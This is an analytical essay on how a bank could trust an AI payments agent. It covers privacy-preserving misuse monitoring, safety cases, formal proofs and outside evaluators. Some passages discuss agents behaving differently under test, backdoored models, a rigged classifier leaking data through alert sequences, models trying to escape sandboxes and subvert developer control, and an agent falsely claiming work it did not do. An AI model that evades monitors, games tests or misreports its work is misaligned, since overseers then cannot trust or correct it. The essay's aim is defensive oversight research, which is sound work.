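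Published systems have been slow. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a multi-party system, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used homomorphic encryption and graphics processors to run BERT-base, an older language model with about 110 million parameters, suitable for sorting text, in about 37 seconds. At that rate, one such system would need more than eight days to process 20,000 short invoices. Newer systems are probably faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster than these to compete with ordinary scanning.

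With homomorphic encryption, the classifier's verdict is encrypted under the customer's key, so a guilty customer could falsely report a clean result. The provider would need proof that the customer had decrypted the verdict honestly. Encrypting the text for the classifier also achieves very little if the language model processes the same text unencrypted on the provider's servers. Both would have to run on encrypted data, and the language model is much larger than the classifier.

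Computing on encrypted data is more practical for narrow tasks. Apple uses homomorphic encryption to match landmarks in users' photographs without learning what the photographs show. A provider could similarly check an encrypted file against a list of known malware, though this would not detect a new attack.

### Summaries instead of conversations

Some safety questions are about groups of users, and a provider can answer them without showing its staff individual conversations. In Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a model notes the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups conversations with similar notes. A model then writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out personal details. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, another model checks the rest for private information, and analysts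 see only the descriptions that remain.

On about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Clio is well suited to finding misuse that nobody had thought to look for. If requests for help with letters about changed bank details began coming from many suppliers' accounts, an analyst might spot a new fraud, and the bank could start checking for it.

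However, software still reads every conversation, and the privacy of the summaries depends on models following instructions. Excluding small groups of conversations also hides an attacker who acts alone.

Differential privacy replaces those instructions with a mathematical limit. Take two collections of data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

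P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's records can change the chance of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the chance can rise by a factor of at most about 1.1, at ε = 1 by about 2.7, and at ε = 5 by about 148.

The usual way to protect a count of users is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. If 1,000 users asked about forged invoices, a count with ε = 0.1 would typically be off by about 10. That is accurate enough to show a rise to 1,500, but it reveals almost nothing about whether any particular user asked. Each release weakens the privacy guarantee, so thirty daily counts at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 3.

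The same mathematics shows why differential privacy can't pick out an attacker. An alarm has to react to one account's behaviour, and differential privacy limits how much that behaviour can change the result. Suppose an alarm goes off for 0.1% of innocent accounts. With ε = 1, one account's behaviour can change that chance by a factor of at most 2.7, so the alarm can go off for at most 0.27% of guilty accounts. Catching 99% of them would require a factor of 990, or an ε of about 6.9, which is very weak privacy protection.

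### Who decides what the software looks for

In 2021, Apple proposed to scan photographs on people's iPhones before uploading them to its cloud storage. The phone would compare each one with a list of fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse, and Apple could examine an account only after a number of matches. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson, Schneier and colleagues argued that such scanning is a form of mass surveillance even if nobody sees the innocent photographs. The phone's owner can't tell what is on the list, and a government could demand additions, such as political images, without anyone having to redesign the system. Apple dropped the plan the following year.

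The objection applies to both of the new business systems, because preventing staff from reading the text does not limit what the classifier may search for. The objection is stronger for AI in one respect. Adding a target to Apple's list required a fingerprint of a particular image. If the classifier is a language model that follows a written policy, adding a sentence to that policy could extend the search to employees who talk to journalists.

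It is weaker in another respect, because Apple would have been searching material on people's own devices, whereas the bank has chosen to send its invoices to a provider that already scans each request. The new systems extend that scan over time. The alternative that Anthropic first imposed, 30 days of storage on its own servers, is worse in almost every way.

The law already makes one exception to the secrecy of conversations. OpenAI has to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as such for people to examine, even for customers with zero data retention. This exception is narrow and easy to defend, but it gives OpenAI's staff a way to see flagged content, and legislators could order the company to use it for other purposes.

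Defenders of private scanning reply that the provider could commit to the classifier and its written policy, attest that nothing else is running, and enter every version in a public log. A secret order to search for something new would then leave a trace. Apple offered something similar in 2021, when it said it would publish a fingerprint of its list of images and include only those supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries.

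This works well if the rules are public and seldom change, but rules for catching attackers have to be secret and updated often. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could try thousands of wordings offline until one passed. Attackers also change their methods, so the provider may have to update the classifier every day. A commitment lets the provider keep the classifier secret, but the log would then show only that version 42 had replaced version 41. A customer could not tell whether the update made the classifier look for a new family of malware or for whistleblowers.

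The log would still make it hard to aim a special version at one firm. To limit what the search covers, someone outside the company would have to read the rules. The hardware could run only versions that several independent reviewers had signed, except for emergency rules, which would expire after three days unless the reviewers approved them. The provider could also publish its old rules after six months so anyone could check them against the log, though attackers would learn something from them. A government might order the reviewers to keep quiet as well, which is a reason to choose them from several countries.

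The provider could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the hidden classifier does not flag any of 1,000 published texts about trade unions or journalism, but this would still only test the classifier on those 1,000 texts.

### What an alert gives away

An alert that contains no text can still reveal something about the organisation it came from. A high-severity alert about biology from a drug company suggests what its laboratories are working on, and a run of fraud alerts from a bank in one week suggests that something has gone wrong there. The provider also learns when the alerts came and how many there were.

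Someone who controlled the classifier could use alerts to leak the text of conversations. Suppose there are 20 categories and three levels of severity, giving 60 kinds of alert. Five alerts in a row can then form 60^5, or about 778 million, different sequences, enough to encode any eight-digit account number. The provider could reduce this risk by sending alerts in daily batches or limiting their number, though this would slow its response to a real attack. Reviewing the classifier and preventing changes to it is a better defence, because the leak requires a classifier written for that purpose.

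### Appeals without the evidence

Banks will set off many false alarms, because their fraud teams handle fraudulent material all day. Suppose an employee pastes 50 scam letters into the agent and asks what they have in common, and the software reports high-severity fraud. OpenAI receives the category and severity and has to decide whether to restrict the account. The bank can look up the conversation and see that it was innocent, but OpenAI can't.

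OpenAI says the customer may choose to share relevant material to appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse without looking at your data* noted that the company had otherwise given few details about how it would handle false positives. The customer may not be able to choose freely. If losing the agent would stop the bank's payments, the bank will feel strong pressure to hand over the text, even though its duty to its clients may forbid that. A wrongly accused employee is in a weaker position still, because the employer decides whether to appeal.

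False alarms are also harder to count. When a provider's staff review alerts, they learn how many are false. Under the new systems, the provider learns this only from customers, who have an interest in calling an alert false. Anthropic at least asks the customer's security team to report back.

A guilty customer could edit a transcript before sharing it, but cryptographic commitments can let the provider detect this. When a message arrives, the provider's system stores a commitment to it. If the bank later appeals, it sends the messages it wants to disclose, with the random values used to make their commitments, and the provider checks them against the stored commitments. Facebook introduced a scheme of this kind in 2016 so that users could report abusive messages from encrypted chats.

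The bank could then show OpenAI the employee's question and leave out the letters, which might name its clients. OpenAI would know that the question was genuine, but not whether the missing messages were harmless. If the system also numbered the messages, OpenAI could see how many the bank had held back.

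## Which claims still need behavioural evidence when proofs are available?

A commitment can convince OpenAI that an employee's question is genuine, but someone still has to judge whether the question was harmless. The bank's five questions about its payments agent divide similarly. The bank can use cryptography, secure hardware and formal verification to answer much of what it wants to know about the vendor's machines, but people have to observe the agent to learn how good its judgement is.

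| The bank's question | Strongest available evidence | Main assumptions | What would show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the model that the evaluators tested? | Attestation that ties each answer to the audited weights, instructions and software; for a small enough model, zero-knowledge proofs for the largest payments | The chip's maker is honest and its keys are secret; for the proofs, the equations match the model | The audited model gives clearly different scores on the same request |
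| Can the agent pay an unapproved account? | A formal proof about the ledger's payment program | Every payment goes through the program, only authorised staff can change the list, and the compiler and hardware work | One payment to an account that was not on the list |
| Will it act well in cases that nobody foresaw? | Tests on fresh invoices, mostly of the dangerous kinds, then checks by clerks on live payments | Later invoices resemble the tested ones, the agent acts the same outside tests, and clerks recognise mistakes | More mistakes in live payments than the tests suggested, or a new kind of mistake |
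| Did the vendor train it on the declared data? | For a small model, a proof of fine-tuning on a committed dataset, plus the vendor's records of all earlier training | The records are honest, and the files came from where the vendor says | The agent reproduces private text that is in no declared dataset |
| Who can read the bank's records? | Attested software in encrypted memory, storage keys that the bank holds, and a log of every access | The hardware protection holds, and the attested software doesn't leak | The bank's records turn up somewhere else |

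Only the question about unforeseen cases depends mainly on behavioural evidence, but observation can also refute the answers to the other questions, even where it could never establish them. Observation is least useful for the question about who can read the records, because someone can copy an invoice without changing anything the agent does. The bank could plant an invoice from an invented supplier, with an email address that appears nowhere else, and wait to see whether anyone writes to that address. A message would be strong evidence of a leak, but getting no message would be very weak evidence that the records hadn't leaked.

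The answer about training data is the weakest of the five, because for everything before fine-tuning the bank relies largely on the vendor's word and a contract that penalises lying.

Tests also predict an AI system's behaviour in unforeseen cases less well than they predict a person's. Sifakis cites experiments in which AI driving systems coped with hard cases but failed easier ones, contrary to what testers often assume. A car that gets through a complicated junction may therefore still fail at a simple one. Likewise, the bank can't test the agent only on ingenious frauds and assume that it will handle the gas bill. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

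### One claim worked through

An assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. The best-known type is the safety case, which comes from safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Suppose the bank's claim is that over the next three months, the agent will pay wrongly on no more than one ordinary invoice in 1,000. The argument has four parts, each with its own evidence:

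- The tested agent was accurate enough. It made 4 wrong payments on 10,000 invoices that the bank chose at random after the vendor had committed to the weights. The upper limit on its error rate, with 95% confidence, is about 0.92 in 1,000.
- The same agent is now at work. The ledger refuses any instruction without an attestation that matches the tested weights, instructions and software.
- The next three months' ordinary invoices will resemble the test. The bank compares the two sets by supplier, currency, amount and format.
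- The agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. The test replayed real invoices through a copy of the live software.

The bank can roughly estimate the chance that each part fails. Say it allows 5% for an unlucky sample, 1% for a false attestation, 10% for a change in the invoices and 5% for a difference between test and live behaviour. The chance that at least one part fails is then at most the sum, 21%, whether or not the failures are connected. Only the 5% for sampling is calculated, and treating it as a probability is a simplification. The other figures are judgements that a different risk officer might double.

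The sum is still useful for deciding what to improve. A perfect proof of the model's identity would lower the total from 21% to 20%. Testing on more recent invoices might halve the 10%, which would lower the total five times as much.

Part of the remaining doubt is about what "ordinary" means. The bank has to define it before the three months begin, or the vendor can describe every failure afterwards as unusual. The claim also excludes fraud, which needs its own assurance case built around the payment ceiling.

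The bank should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the claim. Suppose clerks check 500 randomly chosen ordinary payments a week for 13 weeks, or 6,500 in total. If the error rate is one in 1,000, they would expect six or seven mistakes and would find 12 or more only about 3% of the time. Twelve mistakes would therefore be a good reason to stop and investigate.

### Should the bank trust only proofs?

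Behaviour is worthless as evidence when the vendor could have switched the model or hidden a backdoor in it, because the system or its vendor can stage that behaviour. For those threats, the bank should demand evidence that would be very hard to fake.

A vendor can mislead with a proof by choosing a statement that is true but unhelpful. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the world, which people check by observation. For example, a bank that uses a verified payment program knows that every payment goes through it because someone looked for other routes and tested them.

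Nobody can prove that a language model will read invoices correctly, so anyone who trusted only proofs would have to stop using the agent to read them. That would be reasonable for a £20 million transfer, but for routine invoices it would mean paying clerks, who also make mistakes and whose accuracy can't be proved either.

Many proofs about neural networks concern properties too narrow to matter, but a narrow property can be very important. For example, the daily ceiling applies to only one number in the ledger, yet it limits the bank's loss even if the agent misreads every invoice.

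Narrow proofs also make test results more useful, because a proof of the model's identity connects the bank's tests to tonight's payments.

### What the agent does and what it knows

Sifakis draws a distinction that bears on both views. Behavioural properties are those that people can define from a system's inputs and outputs, and they include safety, security and usefulness. Cognitive properties depend on how the system reaches its decisions. Honesty is one of them. In his notation, an agent x is dishonest about a statement p if

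says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p),

meaning that it asserts p while knowing that p is false. Suppose the payments agent writes "I matched this invoice to its order" when it never opened the order. The bank can find out from its logs that the sentence is false. To call it a lie, the bank would also have to know what information the agent had and how it used it.

Whether a claim is about behaviour is a separate question from whether it is supported by tests or proofs. The rule about approved accounts is behavioural, even though the bank has a proof of it. If Sifakis is right, even a proof covering every output the agent could produce would leave open whether the agent was honest. People who trust only proofs therefore can't get everything they might want from them. People who dismiss proofs as narrow have a point about honesty, but their objection also applies to ordinary tests.

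The bank can answer most of its questions without knowing whether the agent is honest, because it wants the money to reach the right account whatever the agent knew. Cognitive properties matter most in unforeseen cases, where an employer relies on a human clerk's understanding and good faith instead of a rule. Sifakis makes the same point about driving tests. An examiner who passes a human driver assumes that the driver understands the traffic rules and can judge what other drivers intend, but a machine that passes has shown only that its outputs were good enough under test conditions.

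Sifakis goes too far when he says that nobody can determine cognitive properties from external behaviour. Courts regularly infer what a defendant knew from emails, payments and lies told to colleagues. Behaviour can be good evidence of knowledge without being conclusive, and a model's written reasoning and internal activity add to that evidence. The inference is much less secure for a language model, because evaluators cannot assume, as a jury can about a defendant, that its mind works roughly like their own.

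### How errors pass between layers

Evidence about an AI system usually comes in layers, and a sound layer doesn't correct a mistake in the one below it. Suppose a bank proves that its ledger never pays the same invoice number twice. A supplier sends invoice 1047 and later resends it as 1047-A, and the ledger pays both. The proof is valid, but the specification treated the same debt as two debts because the invoice numbers differed.

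An attested score has the same problem, because it can be a true report of an easy test. If 98% of the test invoices are in English, an agent that misreads every invoice in another language can still score 98%. A log that nobody can alter doesn't solve this either. It could accurately record an agent misreading Polish invoices for six months, which would help investigators afterwards, but the agent would have been unsuitable from the first day.

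Good evidence can make these mistakes more damaging. An engineer reports that the agent scored 98% on one set of invoices. A manager tells the board that the agent has a verified accuracy of 98%, and the board cuts the number of clerks who check payments. Those clerks were the most likely to notice the Polish invoices. Anyone who passes on a result should therefore repeat the whole claim, including the test it came from.

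### Do proofs persuade people?

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether a proof makes ordinary customers trust an AI system more. They recruited people in Germany through an online platform and analysed answers from 520 of them. Each participant imagined inheriting €100,000 and choosing how much of it to entrust to an adviser from an online bank.

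The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups got a robo-adviser called FinBot. The first was told nothing about how it had been checked. The second read that TÜV, a German agency best known for inspecting cars, had certified it. The third read that computers had formally proved that it worked correctly. The fourth group got a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | Participants | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
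|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 129 | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 130 | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 133 | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised stated trust. The differences in investment between the three robo-advisers were not statistically significant either. Participants who read about the proof did feel they had a clearer idea of how FinBot worked.

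Tausch and colleagues' experiment does not settle whether proofs affect investment. They see signs of an effect in the median, which was €15,000 higher with a proof, but that reading is too generous. Many people chose round numbers, which can make a median jump, and the verified FinBot also had the largest share of participants who invested nothing (7.5%). Given how widely the answers varied, the average difference between the verified and unchecked FinBots could plausibly be anywhere from about €3,000 in favour of the unchecked one to €12,000 in favour of the verified one.

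News about results had a much larger effect. The researchers told half the participants that the investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Both groups read that the market was partly responsible. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the successful adviser's dependability at 4.91 and the unsuccessful one's at 3.42.

Tausch and colleagues regard this as a problem, because a proof is better evidence of quality than an investment result that depends partly on luck. They are right that people read too much into one result. But the proof they had in mind would show only that FinBot respects a customer's wishes about risk, for example by giving cautious customers low-risk portfolios, and not that it picks good investments. The participants read that there were formal guarantees of FinBot's "correct functioning", which is a much wider claim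 than the proof would support.

The researchers used imaginary money and barely explained formal verification, so the study can't show how informed buyers would react with their own money at stake. It does suggest that a vendor shouldn't expect a proof to win over the public by itself. The bank's risk officers are a better audience because they can ask what the proof covers and assumes.

The researchers advise companies to pay for formal verification only when the benefit is clear and they can explain the results to users. This is sensible if the aim is to persuade customers, but the payment program blocks transfers to unapproved accounts whether or not customers know about the proof.

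### Safety cases before training

Developers and their critics increasingly ask for organised arguments about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It left out companies that build products on those models. The proposal would therefore not cover a vendor that built its payments agent on someone else's model, and the bank would have to ask for a separate safety case for the agent.

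In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

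According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), the documents should cover the model's alignment training, the sandbox that contains it and the systems that monitor it. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

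Such a case would rest mostly on behavioural evidence, from monitoring and from attempts to break out of the sandbox. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what the agents do, which cryptographic commitments could help provide. Containment is the part best suited to formal proof, because "no message leaves this network" is a fairly precise specification. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and has its strongest models continually try to escape their sandboxes. An escape would reveal a flaw in the sandbox, but a run of failed attempts would not prove that there are no flaws.

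OpenAI has since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI published perplexity figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. An attested test could make the figures verifiable, but perplexity would still miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, a limitation that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges.

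### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them. Testing only the finished model comes too late to catch harm it can do inside the company long before release, and doesn't cover the company's own procedures, on which the danger partly depends. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, which would make their work a natural check on a safety case.

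OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

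This work would combine behavioural evidence with source code, training data, internal analysis of models and conversations with staff. It should expose many mistakes that an outsider would miss. But evaluators who receive selected records have to trust the company's selection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but argues that the terms give less than the employee-level access that Altman promised. Cryptographic commitments to the full training logs would let evaluators check that nobody had removed anything later, but not that the company had logged everything in the first place.

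Evaluators also need to be free to report what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions. However, it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

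Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are another difficulty. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly, and the two companies already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. They are right, because a reader who can't see the underlying records has to rely on the evaluator's independence.

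### Independent certification

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants governments to require outside testing. The Decoder reports that he proposed mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency able to block dangerous models. He compares this to aircraft inspection. His scheme would rest mainly on behavioural evidence, but testing alone cannot establish the failure rates expected of aircraft.

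In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) propose a voluntary certificate based on what happens after deployment. They distinguish a system's outputs, such as benchmark scores, from its outcomes, meaning its effects on people and institutions. They found that none of the ten existing standards, laws and labels they compared required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. For the payments agent, good evidence might be a fall in late payments to suppliers with no rise in fraud, preferably compared with similar branches that don't use the agent.

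Their certificate would therefore rest on behavioural evidence from real use, which independent assessors would check. They respond to the objection that this evidence doesn't yet exist by noting that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident reports. They say these could support the lowest tier of certificate. But much of this material is evidence about outputs, which they criticise elsewhere in the paper. A buyer could easily mistake a lowest-tier certificate for evidence of good outcomes.

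They also expect certificates to help buyers reward trustworthy companies. This may not work with the public, since the TÜV label did not raise trust in the robo-adviser experiment. It is more plausible with professional buyers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, a voluntary standard for data security audits, which spread because large companies began to demand it from their suppliers. The bank could demand a similar certificate when it next negotiates with the vendor, provided the contract names the model, the work and the period the certificate must cover.
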